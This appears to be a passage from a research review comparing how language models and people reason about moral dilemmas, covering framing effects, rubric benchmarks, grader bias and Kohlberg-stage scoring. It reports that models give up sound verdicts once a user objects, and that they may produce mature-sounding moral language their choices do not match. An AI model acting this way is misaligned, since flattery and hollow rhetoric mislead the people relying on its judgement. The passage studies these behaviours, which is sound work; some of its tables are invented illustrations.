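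Danica Dillion, who led the study that first reported the close match, has since replied to this criticism with Liu and colleagues in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (2026). They point out that some of the reworded scenarios barely make sense. In one, a person rescues a tree from an injured kitten, and in another, an elderly mosquito tries to catch a lift. When the researchers asked people how confusing the scenarios were, these reworded ones got the highest scores. People also disagreed more about how to rate them.

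Dillion and colleagues wrote 72 rewordings of their own, which changed morally important features, such as the harm caused or the person's intention, but still described plausible events. The correlations between four models and people on these rewordings ranged from 0.89 to 0.95, and the models' errors were not reliably larger than on the originals.

Dillion and colleagues also reanalysed the scenarios from Schröder and colleagues. On average, the models' ratings were 1.08 points further from people's on the reworded versions than on the originals. Adjusting for how confusing people found each scenario reduced this gap to 0.63. Also adjusting for how much people disagreed reduced it to 0.44, which was no longer statistically significant. With only 30 pairs, though, the remaining gap could plausibly be from −0.21 to 1.08 points. Dillion and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree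 about a scenario because it is hard, in which case the adjustment would hide a real weakness in the models.

Confusion doesn't explain every failure. Campaigning to release "rightfully convicted prisoners" is odd but easy to understand. When the wording changed from "wrongfully convicted" to "rightfully convicted", GPT-4o-mini's rating only went from 3.86 to 3.81, while people's average fell from 2.60 to −1.35. People also disagreed more about this reworded scenario than about any other, perhaps because some misread "rightfully" too.

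The evidence against the older models is therefore fairly strong for small edits to familiar sentences, but not for new situations in general. In Dillion and colleagues' results, GPT-5's ratings correlated at 0.97 with people's across the original and reworded scenarios combined.

Researchers can also change the moral question unintentionally. An earlier study reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini was more willing than GPT-4o to sacrifice one person to save several. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) traced GPT-4o's apparent reluctance in the trolley case to refusals to answer. The original prompt was worded "Should I...?", which sounds like someone at the switch asking for advice. When he asked "Is it morally permissible...?" instead, 99 percent of GPT-4o's answers favoured the sacrifice.

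Asking whether a sacrifice is permissible differs from asking for advice about it, since a person may think the sacrifice is permissible and still advise against it. But under either wording, a refusal is not a moral objection. A researcher who counts refusals as judgments against the sacrifice will attribute a moral principle to the model when its answers reflect only a safety policy.

In *Between Rules and Reality*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) took moral dilemmas and added details that psychologists know shift human judgement, such as a close relationship or a better outcome. Nearly all of the 22 models they tested became more willing to break a moral rule. This shift was in the same direction as people's, but the kinds of detail that affected models most were different from those that affected people most.

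### Order and framing effects in people

People also change their answers for reasons that shouldn't matter. In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the safer programme was described as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it. When the same programme was described as letting 400 people die, only 22 percent chose it.

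In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether training in philosophy protects people from being influenced by question order. They gave moral dilemmas in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. The order affected all three groups' answers by similar amounts and even influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

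In a 2015 follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman used trolley problems and a version of the disease problem. They made some participants pause and think about other ways of describing the case. This didn't reduce the effects, and philosophers who called themselves experts on these issues were no less susceptible to them.

In some experiments, it isn't clear whether a change to the question should affect the answer. People are less willing to save five others by pushing a man off a footbridge than by diverting a trolley towards one person. Garcia and colleagues call this a framing effect and also found it in two GPT-3.5 models. However, many philosophers think using someone's body to stop a trolley is morally different from causing a death as a side effect. On their view, a respondent who gives different verdicts is noticing that difference.

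Even when a change to the question clearly shouldn't matter, a reversed answer counts less against the respondent if the dilemma is close. Suppose a new label multiplies the odds of choosing the first option by 2.7. The probability of that choice would rise from 50 to 73 percent in an evenly balanced dilemma, but only from 95 to 98 percent if the respondent already strongly favoured it. Most reversals will therefore happen in dilemmas where either answer is defensible. A reversal is a more serious problem in a clear case, such as whether to run over a pedestrian.

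The cause of the instability also matters, because some causes, such as a preference for the letter B, have nothing to do with morality. But someone who has just condemned pushing the man may then condemn diverting the trolley because it seems inconsistent to allow one and forbid the other. Treating similar cases alike is a moral consideration, even if the order of the questions shouldn't decide which verdict changes.

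It is hard to measure instability in people and models in the same way. A person asked the same question 16 times will notice and repeat the first answer, whereas a model can start each time without a record of the others. Researchers therefore usually give each wording to a different group of people and compare the groups. If approval falls from 60 to 50 percent, at least one person in ten would have answered differently under the other wording, but many more may have changed in opposite directions and cancelled each other out. Comparing this group difference with how often a model reverses its individual answers makes people look steadier than they are. A fairer comparison uses the change in the overall share of approving answers for both, as Cheung and colleagues' human comparison allows.

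### Follow-up questions and pushback

In all of these model experiments, the researchers recorded the answer to a question and asked no follow-ups. Kohlberg's interviewers asked why, changed the facts and argued for the other side. People often give a one-sentence answer at first and explain more when questioned further, while a chatbot tends to write several paragraphs straight away. Comparing first answers therefore favours the model, but comparing a full human interview with a single model reply may favour the person.

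A follow-up can also pressure the respondent. Post-training rewards answers that people like, and people like agreement, so a model may give up a sound verdict as soon as a user objects. This tendency is called sycophancy.

*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) tested how models' responses to an opposing moral view change with its distance from their own answer on a rating scale. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max, adopted views close to their own fairly readily, but became much less likely to do so past a certain distance, which varied by model. Newer models tended to accept views further from their own. The pattern seems specific to moral judgement, because in a comparison check three of the four models showed no reliable effect of distance, and Qwen-3.7-Max didn't move towards the other view at all.

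These results don't fit simple sycophancy, because a model that simply agreed with whatever it was told would also adopt distant views. They resemble a 1960s theory by the psychologists Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland, who argued that people are open to opinions near their own and reject those outside a certain range. A model could be open to nearby views without weighing the reasons for them, so a researcher who wants to test whether it weighs reasons has to vary the quality of the argument. The figures in this table are invented.

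| Follow-up after the first verdict | Verdicts that change |
|---|---|
| "Please answer again" | 10% |
| "I disagree" | 25% |
| A bad argument for the other side | 38% |
| A good argument for the other side, equally long | 40% |

In this example, 10 percent of verdicts change by chance. Disagreement adds 15 percentage points, offering any argument adds another 13, and making it a good argument adds only 2. The model responds to being challenged, but the quality of the argument has little effect. A researcher who tried only the good argument would have seen 40 percent of verdicts change and might have called the model open-minded. Researchers would need to give people the same four follow-ups before concluding that people do better.

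Follow-up questions can also supply the reasoning they are meant to reveal. An interviewer who asks whether Heinz violated the druggist's rights tells the respondent that rights may be relevant. Asking only the humans or only the models that question gives one group a hint the other lacks. The simplest way to avoid this is to use the same script for both, starting with neutral questions such as "Why?" and "Is there anything else?" before raising any particular consideration. Graders can then separately score the answers given before and after the hints.

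*Beyond Sycophancy* also tested the effect of rewording alone by having GPT-4o rewrite a fifth of the dilemmas in two new ways. A model's most common rating was the same for all three wordings in 50 to 75 percent of these dilemmas, depending on the model. However, the wording hardly affected how the dilemmas ranked, with correlations of at least 0.87. For these models, a single rating is less reliable than a comparison between dilemmas.

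### Roles and languages

Many researchers assign the model a role, which can change both its answer and the task itself. In *Political Bias in LLMs*, Münker (2025) had models answer moral questions as people with particular political views. The answers varied a lot between repetitions and matched those of real people only weakly. Answers given in a conservative role were especially unlike those of actual conservatives.

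More detailed roles don't solve the problem. Dillion and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 the age, sex, education, religion and other details of 16,000 survey participants from 32 countries and asked it to answer 36 questions about family values as each of them. The correlation between its answers and the participants' was 0.28. The model did better when it had no role and instead estimated what share of people would choose each answer.

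Asking a model how most Americans would judge Heinz tests how well it predicts other people's opinions. A person could predict those opinions perfectly without having any view about Heinz. Researchers comparing moral reasoning therefore shouldn't compare a model's prediction of the majority view with people's own judgments of what is right.

The effect of an instruction also depends on what the researcher measures. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), for example, found nearly identical profiles of Kohlberg's stages across three types of prompt.

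*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* also reports that the language of the question affected how Iranians answered the trolley problem. Those who read it in English were more likely to sacrifice one person to save others, while those who read it in Persian more often chose to do nothing. Readers of the Arabic version preferred to flip the switch. Psychologists often explain such differences by saying that a foreign language feels less emotional.

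A model doesn't have a first language the way a person does. It may have trained on far more English than Persian, but it didn't grow up speaking either. So even a perfect translation can't make the Persian question the same experience for a model as for someone who grew up in Tehran. A researcher can still question both the model and the person in each language and check whether the difference between them persists.

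### What equivalent wording would mean

Identical wording can set different tasks for people and models, making the comparison unequal. A survey participant who reads "Should I push him?" knows that it is a hypothetical question in a study, but a chatbot may respond as if the user were really deciding whether to push someone. A person told to "Respond with one word only" can still think before answering, while a model may have to answer immediately unless it is one of the newer models that reason before replying.

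Studies also often give people and models different instructions or examples along with the questions. Schröder and colleagues gave both the same instructions, including a warning that some of the behaviour would seem bizarre, but they also gave the models examples with ratings, as the earlier study had done. Aharoni and colleagues gave GPT-4 a length limit that the students didn't have.

Survey designers face a similar problem when they write questions for people from different backgrounds. They ask test participants to explain a question in their own words, and rewrite it if the explanations differ. A researcher could do the same with a model, for example by asking whether the question is about what the character should do, what the law allows or what the user should do next. The model's explanation may not reflect how it produces its answers, but a wrong explanation is a sign that it may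 have misread the question. Models can also help identify questions that people would find unclear. In Dillion and colleagues' study, GPT-5's predictions of how confusing people would find each scenario correlated at 0.81 with people's own ratings.

If it isn't clear which wording is fairest, the researcher can give several wordings to both the models and the humans and publish the results for each. For example, graders could mark answers out of 10 for each of three versions of the Heinz question.

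| Wording | Model | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Should Heinz steal the drug? Why?" | 7.4 | 6.2 | 1.2 |
| "What should Heinz do, and why?" | 6.6 | 6.5 | 0.1 |
| "A friend asks you what Heinz should do. What do you tell her?" | 6.4 | 6.2 | 0.2 |

The model scores 0.5 points higher than people on average, but most of this lead comes from the first wording. A researcher who used only that wording would report that the model reasons much better than people, even though the two tie under the second wording.

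## Who grades the answers and how much style counts

A reader rates a chatbot's answer to the Heinz dilemma 6 out of 7 for usefulness, and a trained scorer puts the same answer at Stage 4. These marks don't conflict, because the rating reports the reader's impression and the stage classifies the reason given in the answer.

| Grader | What the score measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lay readers | How good the answer seems to them | A pleasant, well-written answer can seem better reasoned than it is |
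| Experts with a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain | How many of the points the answer covers | A good point that isn't on the list earns nothing |
| Trained scorers with a manual | What kind of reason the answer gives, such as one of Kohlberg's stages | The score is only as good as the theory behind the manual |
| Model judges | Whatever their instructions ask for, as another model applies them | Their mistakes may favour one style of writing |

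Lay readers' ratings measure how good an answer seems to them. The quality of its reasoning depends on whether the considerations are relevant, whether the conclusion follows from them and whether something important is missing. Well-reasoned answers often get high ratings, but advice to confess to your sister and pay her back may be well reasoned and still annoy most readers.

### A chatbot against The Ethicist

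Several comparisons of models with professional advisers have relied on readers' impressions. In *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) took 50 questions from ten advice columns and showed each of 404 people one question with both the columnist's answer and ChatGPT's. People found ChatGPT's answers more balanced, complete and empathetic.

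In 2025 Danica Dillion and three colleagues published a comparison of advice from GPT-4o and from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 Americans rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They found GPT-4o's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, with no reliable difference in nuance. GPT-4o also used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which could explain part of its lead but not all.

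In the preprint's title, GPT-4o "Outperforms Expert Ethicist in Providing Moral Guidance". The published version has the more careful title *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. The word "perceived" matters because 900 readers can establish which advice people prefer but not which is better. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a similar objection in Scientific American, saying that someone who reads the answers quickly may have trouble accepting one that Appiah reached after long thought.

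Researchers at the Wharton School had already asked more experienced readers to judge the advice. Their first results appeared in *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice* (2023), and a fuller account followed in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026). They used 20 dilemmas that the column published after GPT-4's release, so the model couldn't have seen Appiah's answers. Readers who rated the advice one piece at a time gave GPT-4 and Appiah similar marks. When readers had to choose between the two, people recruited online picked GPT-4's advice 59.6 percent of the time, MBA students 51.3 percent, and a panel of academics and clergy 55.5 percent.

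The panel's result is the one that bears on Marcus's objection, but only 11 panel members made these choices, so their underlying preference for GPT-4 could plausibly be anywhere from about 34 to 75 percent. The result is some evidence against experts strongly preferring Appiah, but they could still moderately prefer either Appiah or GPT-4.

### What readers believe about the author

Meincke and colleagues then gave the same dilemmas to 642 people recruited online. One group saw no advice and said whether they would rather hear from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI for 27.4 percent of the dilemmas. Another group read both pieces of advice, labeled by source, and preferred the AI's 46.8 percent of the time. Without labels, the figure was 53.7 percent.

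The large jump from 27.4 percent is hard to interpret because the question also changed, from whose advice people would want to which advice was more useful. The effect of the labels is much clearer, because people were randomly assigned to see them or not and the advice was identical. Knowing the source lowered the share who chose the AI's advice by about seven percentage points.

Garcia and colleagues asked readers to guess whether a human or an AI had written each answer, and paid them a small bonus for each correct guess. Readers were right 64 percent of the time when the AI answers came from the older of two GPT-3.5 models and 71 percent when they came from the newer one, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing. They took typos, short answers and words such as "I" as signs of a human author. The word "appropriate" helped them identify the models' answers, because the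 models tended to repeat it from the question.

Readers agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written, regardless of who wrote them, though the difference was not reliable for dilemmas about directly harming someone in the set with the newer model. Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias. But these beliefs were not randomly assigned, so the disagreement may have come first. A reader who finds an answer cold or wrong may conclude that a machine wrote it. The Wharton labels are better evidence that belief itself affects ratings.

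This bias works against models, so it can't explain why readers who don't know the source often prefer a model's answer.

### The argument that style explains the preference

In November 2025, Warren, Nichols and colleagues responded to the moral Turing test of Aharoni and colleagues with *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*. They attribute GPT-4's high ratings to its writing style. Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) summarise this finding in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*. They say that specialised language and advanced psycholinguistic features (measurable properties of wording) can lead readers to see a machine as morally superior. Aharoni and his co-author Eddy Nahmias published a rejoinder to Warren, Nichols and colleagues in the same journal volume.

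The original test had only ten pairs of passages, and the passages in every pair differed in author, wording and reasons. An analysis of those pairs can show that readers preferred passages with certain features, but it can't easily show that the features caused the preference. We need four premises to conclude that style explains the preference.

1. Models and people write differently. This is well supported, at least for older models. In *A linguistic comparison between human- and AI-generated content*, factual news stories by three models had more than twice the rate of positive-emotion words found in human ones, and less than half the rate of informal language.

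2. These differences affect how readers judge moral answers. The evidence here is mostly correlational. Liew and colleagues asked 758 people to imagine getting moral advice from a chatbot, and those who saw chatbots as more intelligent and likeable also saw them as more moral. But a person who simply likes AI would give high marks on all three.

3. The effect is large enough to account for the preference. This is doubtful for the comparisons with Appiah. The Wharton researchers gave GPT-4 one of his columns to imitate, so that style would differ less, and readers without labels still chose its advice slightly more often than his. One sample column probably didn't remove every difference, though, and Meincke and colleagues accept that their readers judged the advice and its delivery together.

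4. The features that readers liked have nothing to do with good reasoning. Without this premise, style could explain the whole preference and the readers could still be right.

Garcia and colleagues came closest to directly testing whether wording matters. They had GPT-3.5 "humanize" the older model's answers by shortening them, adding typos and imitating human examples, then showed the results to 77 new readers. These readers found the source harder to detect than earlier readers had, and they did not share the earlier readers' leaning towards the model's answers on dilemmas about direct harm. The researchers took this as a sign that linguistic quality probably affects how acceptable a moral judgement seems.

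However, the older model's lead on those dilemmas was not statistically reliable to begin with, so there was little to remove. Neither length nor typos predicted agreement in any of the three sets of answers. Content seemed to matter more. Readers agreed less with answers that used words about costs and benefits, such as "lives" and "save", and more with answers that used "murder". The measure of agreement also gave equal weight to the verdict and the justification, so an answer could score well because readers shared its verdict.

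A model's usual style can also count against it. In four of the 20 Wharton dilemmas, people who read the advice chose the AI less often than people who had not read it. These dilemmas were less emotional than the rest and covered subjects such as moving somebody's unattended beach gear. Appiah said clearly what to do, whereas GPT-4's advice was more abstract.

### When clarity is part of the reasoning

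Defenders of the readers can reply that some of what critics call style belongs to the reasoning. Consider three answers to the Heinz dilemma.

- "He should steal it. Her life matters more."
- "He should steal it. She will die without the drug, and he can pay the druggist back later, but nobody can bring her back."
- "This is a heartbreaking situation, and Heinz's love for his wife is deeply moving. He should steal it, because her precious life matters more."

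The second answer is longer and more complete than the first because it adds the consideration that one loss is reversible and the other isn't. A grader should reward that. The third is the longest, but its extra words add only warmth. A reader, especially one in Heinz's position, may have good reasons to prefer it to the first, but they aren't evidence that its moral reasoning is better.

One way to tell style from reasoning is to delete a phrase and see whether the argument for the verdict changes. Deleting "nobody can bring her back" removes a step from the argument, while deleting "deeply moving" leaves it intact. Clear wording is harder to classify. If a muddled sentence hides whether the author thinks the druggist has any rights, the grader can't give credit for that view, because it may not be there and tidying the sentence would add it.

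Clarity and completeness are partly qualities of good reasoning, so a grader who ignored them would be unfair to anyone who reasoned carefully. But post-training makes them easy for a model to produce, so they are weaker evidence of competence in a model than in a person.

### Separating the wording from the reasons

Researchers can control for style in several ways, each of which leaves something behind.

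Matching the length of answers is the simplest way to control for style. It works best if the researcher gives people and models the same limit before they write, because cutting a finished answer may remove a reason along with the padding. The limit also has to leave enough room for reasoning, and 30 words is too few to show much.

Another option is to have one writer, or one model, paraphrase every answer into the same voice. Nature Asia describes research by Zhivar Sourati and colleagues, who asked three language models to rewrite thousands of human texts. The rewriting cut the variation in writing complexity by 21 to 50 percent, so at least half remained. In 87 percent of cases, the rewritten text scored above 0.95 for similarity in meaning to the original. Such scores suggest that the general sense was kept, but they can miss a small change that matters morally, such as "to shame him"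 becoming "to shave him". A model may also repair a weak argument while rewriting it.

Blind grading removes the effect of knowing the author. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, clinicians compared psychological advice from a newspaper's expert with advice from a GPT-4 system. The researchers first made small edits to the system's answers to remove signs of AI writing, such as bullet points. The clinicians rated empathy and scientific quality separately and guessed who had written each text. Their guesses show how blind the grading was. If graders guess correctly 71 percent of the time, as Garcia and colleagues' readers did with the newer model, hiding the names has only partly worked.

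Separate scores for content and style help only if graders can judge the two independently. A grader who likes an answer may score it higher on both, which psychologists call a halo effect. In a stricter method, one team lists the considerations in each answer in plain words, and another grades the lists without seeing the answers. This removes nearly all the style, but it can also lose the connections between the considerations, so the lists have to include those connections.

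Professional graders may be better at looking past polish. The University of Warwick reports that students' written work became more polished after ChatGPT's launch, with no corresponding change in grades. If the content stayed the same, this suggests that examiners looked past the polish, but they may have been swayed by it if the content got worse.

In the best experiment, researchers would rewrite the human answers in the model's style and the model's answers in a human style, check that the reasons hadn't changed, and show each of the four versions to different readers. These ratings out of 7 are invented.

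| | Human wording | Model wording |
|---|---|---|
| Human reasons | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Model reasons | 5.2 | 6.0 |

An ordinary comparison would include only the versions that scored 5.0 and 6.0, and the model would appear to be a full point ahead. The other two versions show that wording accounts for 0.8 points of that gap and reasons for only 0.2. Garcia and colleagues' "humanized" answers match the version in this table that puts the model's reasons in human wording. They didn't test human reasons in the model's wording.

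### Scoring against a rubric

Another approach is to check each answer for specific points instead of asking which answer readers like. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does this with 1,000 moral scenarios. In some, a person wants advice, and in others, an AI has to act by itself. Fifty-three people with expertise in moral philosophy wrote the rubrics, and a second expert reviewed each one. The rubrics contain 23,018 criteria, with at least 20 for every scenario.

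Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3. An answer scores 100 if it meets every criterion with a positive weight and none with a negative weight, and 0 if it meets every negative criterion and no positive ones. A short rubric for the Heinz dilemma might look like this.

| Criterion | Weight | Does the answer do this? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises that the wife will die without the drug | +3 | Yes | 3 of 3 |
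| Considers the druggist's claim to payment | +2 | No | 0 of 2 |
| Explains why one consideration outweighs another | +3 | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Suggests a practical next step | +1 | No | 0 of 1 |
| Recommends threatening the druggist | −3 | No | 3 of 3 |

The answer earns 9 of 12 points, or 75 percent. The rubric doesn't reward a warm tone or elegant prose. An answer can get full marks whether or not it approves of the theft. Chiu and colleagues checked this by having experts write high-quality answers for opposite conclusions in 30 scenarios. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, where 1 is full marks, so the rubrics didn't noticeably favour either side.

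The main results cover 14 reasoning models from 2025, which write out their thinking before they reply. Chiu and colleagues graded this thinking, or a summary of it where the developer doesn't release the original. The table gives the average share of criteria the models satisfied.

| Type of criterion | Satisfied |
|---|---|
| Identifies the relevant considerations | 52.7% |
| Reasons clearly | 53.6% |
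| Explains how the considerations weigh against each other | 47.9% |
| Gives useful guidance | 50.1% |
| Avoids harmful advice | 81.1% |

The models seem much better at avoiding harm than at weighing considerations. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, because even an empty answer would meet a negative criterion, such as not recommending that someone threaten the druggist.

Length remains a problem too, since a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. In the five model families compared, the largest model never had the best basic score, and Chiu and colleagues suggest that smaller models may score well because they write out more steps. They also report a corrected score, which is the basic score multiplied by 1,000 and divided by the average answer length in characters. A model that scores 60 with 2,000 characters drops to 30, below one that scores 45 with 1,000. The correction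 penalises both padding and extra discussion of a difficult case.

### Whether the rubrics were too strict

The basic scores on *MoReBench* look mediocre. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that this is largely because of the rubrics. The experts were asked to write criteria that most good answers would meet, but many of their criteria were too specific. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria in the public half of the benchmark and rewrite the overly specific ones, with Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewing the changes. After 44 percent of the criteria were rewritten, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

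They also gave models the experts' own task of writing a rubric. Rubrics by three leading models covered 84 to 89 percent of what was in the experts' rubrics, while the same models' ordinary answers covered 68 to 72 percent. This supports their view that an ordinary answer leaves out points the model could have made, though people giving advice also leave things out.

Still, the list-writing test may be too easy. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered 85.7 percent, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either small, old models know nearly everything that philosophers consider relevant, or a long list of general points will match most rubrics. Zhu and Lazar favour the first explanation, but accept that writing a list doesn't show that a model can organise the points into a good argument.

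The rewritten criteria are broader and easier to meet, so scores would have gone up even if the original ones had been fair. Rescoring the low-, medium- and high-quality answers that experts wrote for *MoReBench* would be a useful check. Zhu and Lazar would have a strong case if the poor answers still scored low, but if those also jumped to nearly 90, the new rubrics would be too lenient to measure much.

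They also point out that without human answers to the same task, nobody can say whether a score of 60 is better or worse than a person's. The closest thing to a human baseline is a set of high-quality expert answers, which scored only 0.53 to 0.55. Those experts wrote about 500 words on 30 scenarios, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the models'. But if philosophers trying to write a good answer fall well short of full marks, a model that also falls short hasn't necessarily reasoned badly.

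### How model judges go wrong

Checking 23,018 criteria by hand for every new model would be impractical, so both studies used a model judge, GPT-oss-120b. A model judge is inexpensive and isn't subject to fatigue, but it has biases. Model judges often favour longer answers, and some favour text that resembles their own. When they compare two answers, the order can affect which one wins. Researchers can reduce these biases by judging each pair in both orders and by using judges from several developers. Other studies, such as *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, have applied Kohlberg's stages to models' answers.

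Chiu and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-oss-120b, with human experts on 7,176 decisions about whether an answer met a criterion. They measured agreement separately for each of three models and each of two kinds of scenario, and took the lowest of the five results as the judge's score. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement and random answers would get about 50, GPT-oss-120b scored 76. The best judge, GPT-5, scored 77 and cost about 80 times as much.

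A judge can make many mistakes without spoiling a comparison, provided it makes them equally often for both sides. Suppose people and a model each truly meet 60 percent of the criteria, and the judge recognises nine in ten of the points they make. It also gives credit for some points that aren't there. If it does this for 25 percent of the missing points in people's answers, and for 40 percent in the model's because fluent prose sounds as if it covers everything, the results are:

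people: 0.9 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 64 percent

model: 0.9 × 60 + 0.40 × 40 = 70 percent

The model gains a six-point lead without reasoning any better. Human graders can make the same mistake.

The remedy is to measure the judge's accuracy separately on human and model answers. Chiu and colleagues checked the judge only on model answers, which was reasonable for a benchmark that ranks models. Before using the same judge to compare models with people, a researcher would need to have experts grade a few hundred human answers too, and then count how often the judge credits human and model answers for points they don't contain.

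## Scoring language models on Kohlberg's stages

Kohlberg's stages come with decades of human scores, which a new rubric would lack. A researcher who scores a model's answers on the scale can look up which people score the same and claim, for example, that the model reasons like a graduate student. Whether that claim is justified depends mostly on whether a score means the same thing for a model as for a person.

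### Early scores

*Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (2023), by four Microsoft researchers, tested seven models on five of the original stories from the Defining Issues Test and four new ones. The researchers left out the original story about a doctor and an overdose because most models wouldn't answer it. A post-conventional consideration earned 40 points if the model ranked it first, 30 if second, 20 if third and 10 if fourth. To offset order effects, the researchers shuffled each story into 48 versions.

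| Respondent | Average P-score |
|---|---|
| Junior high school pupils | about 20 |
| GPT-3 | 29.84 |
| Senior high school pupils | about 30 |
| Random choice | 30.56 |
| College students and average adults | 40–46 |
| Graduate students | 53–63 |
| GPT-4 | 55.68 |

Choosing statements at random scores about as well as a student in senior high school. GPT-3 got a similar score by often picking the statements in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, regardless of their content, so its score isn't evidence of its level of moral development.

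GPT-4's scores vary widely between stories. *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports scores from 87 for a headmaster who wants to stop a student newspaper to 31 for the escaped prisoner, where random choice would get 25. Without the newspaper story, GPT-4's average would be 51.75, just below the graduate range.

Khandelwal and colleagues also machine-translated the test into five other languages and had native speakers check the translations. GPT-4's average fell to 42.39 in Hindi, which is typical of adults. Its score on the Heinz dilemma fell from 64 to 27, close to chance. ChatGPT averaged 25.63 in Hindi, which is below chance. A sound translation shouldn't lower a model's level of moral development, so these scores probably also measure how well the model reads the language.

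*Potential Benefits of Employing Large Language Models in Research in Moral Education* (2023) reports a single run of a shorter test with 24 questions. ChatGPT chose the post-conventional option in 11 of them, which gave it a score of 45.83. The median for undergraduates was 50, which ChatGPT would have matched with one more post-conventional answer.

On Lind's test, the two versions of ChatGPT that Rashid and colleagues studied had average C-scores of 19.32 (the older version) and 29.03. Random ratings would average about 22, so the older version's score, though classed as "medium" competence, is not evidence of competence. Averaged over 50 runs, both versions rated the Stage 6 arguments highest, but within a single run this preference was often weak, and some runs scored in the "low" range.

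### Thirteen models and six dilemmas

All of these tests supply the considerations, whereas *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* went back to open questions. It tested 13 models, ranging from the small Ministral 8B to DeepSeek R1 and including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, though newer models have since overtaken all of them. The models answered the Heinz dilemma and five others, about a runaway trolley, a lifeboat, a doctor deciding whether to tell a patient the truth, stolen food and a broken promise. Each prompt told the model to answer directly, to reason step by step, or to answer as a moral philosopher. Language models acting as judges then assigned each of the more than 600 answers to a stage.

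| Stage | Models' answers | Human reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

Stages 5 and 6 account for 86 percent of the models' answers and about 20 percent of the human reference.

Changing the model, prompt or dilemma made little difference to the stage score. Larger models tended to score higher, but size explained only 5 percent of the variation in stage, and even the lowest-scoring model averaged 5.00. The average by prompt was 5.20 for the direct question, 5.48 for step-by-step reasoning and 5.61 for the philosopher role. These differences weren't statistically reliable, though with 13 models a modest effect would be easy to miss. Averages for the six dilemmas ranged from 5.28 for the stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley.

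The researchers also found that some models gave Stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices the researchers consider more typical of Stage 3 or 4, a mismatch they call moral decoupling. It was greatest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B, two models trained to reason at length before answering. Across all the models, reasons and choices were fairly strongly associated (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1).

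### The argument for moral ventriloquism

The researchers explain these results with the hypothesis of "moral ventriloquism", which is that post-training has taught models to talk like mature moral reasoners without the development that normally leads people to talk that way. They accept that behaviour alone can't prove this.

1. Models mostly give Stage 5 and 6 reasons, while most adults give lower ones.
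2. A model that had really developed moral reasoning would resemble people. Its stage would rise with its size, vary between dilemmas and settle mostly at Stage 4.
3. The models don't show this pattern, and some make choices that don't fit their reasons.
4. Post-training rewards high-stage language whether or not there is any reasoning behind it.
5. So the models have probably learned the language without the reasoning.

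The conclusion could well be true. A good transcript never rules it out, because of the facsimile problem, and there is separate evidence that models can produce moral language on demand. Simmons, in *Moral Mimicry*, found that older models gave liberal or conservative moral justifications to match the political identity assigned in the prompt. Models can also reproduce Kohlberg's scale, including which end is supposed to be better. Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025), in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Six Large Language Models*, asked models what percentage of their own decisions belonged at each stage. All six described their reasoning as more sophisticated than typical human reasoning.

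### Whether reasoning has to develop as it does in people

Ministral 8B and DeepSeek R1 are separate systems from different companies, not one system at two ages. This undermines the second premise, that a larger model is like an older child. To look for anything like development, researchers would have to question one model repeatedly during its training.

Even if testers found no development, the model might still be able to reason. An adult who learns chess from a book may skip the mistakes that children make and still play well. The best defence of the premise that reasoning requires development comes from Kohlberg's theory. Crain explains that Kohlberg believed people work their way to new stages when others challenge their views, rather than learning them directly from parents and teachers. If he was right, we should be suspicious of Stage 5 language that a developer has trained into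 a model. However, his theory describes how children come to reason and doesn't define reasoning. To find out whether a model uses the considerations it mentions, a tester still has to change the case and see whether the answer changes.

It is hard to see why a good reasoner should score at Stage 4, where most adults do. Higher stages are better on Kohlberg's scale, so a system that reasoned better than most adults should score above them. A group of moral philosophers would probably fail to match the human reference too. If low scores are taken as evidence that models can't reason and high scores as evidence that they are only pretending to, a model can pass only by scoring near the human average.

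### High scores and steady scores

Kohlberg's scale stops at Stage 6, so if several models reason well enough to get near the top on every dilemma, their scores will hardly vary with size, prompt or dilemma. Psychologists call this a ceiling effect. The stages are also so broad that an answer about the druggist's right to payment and one about a patient's right to the truth can both be at Stage 5.

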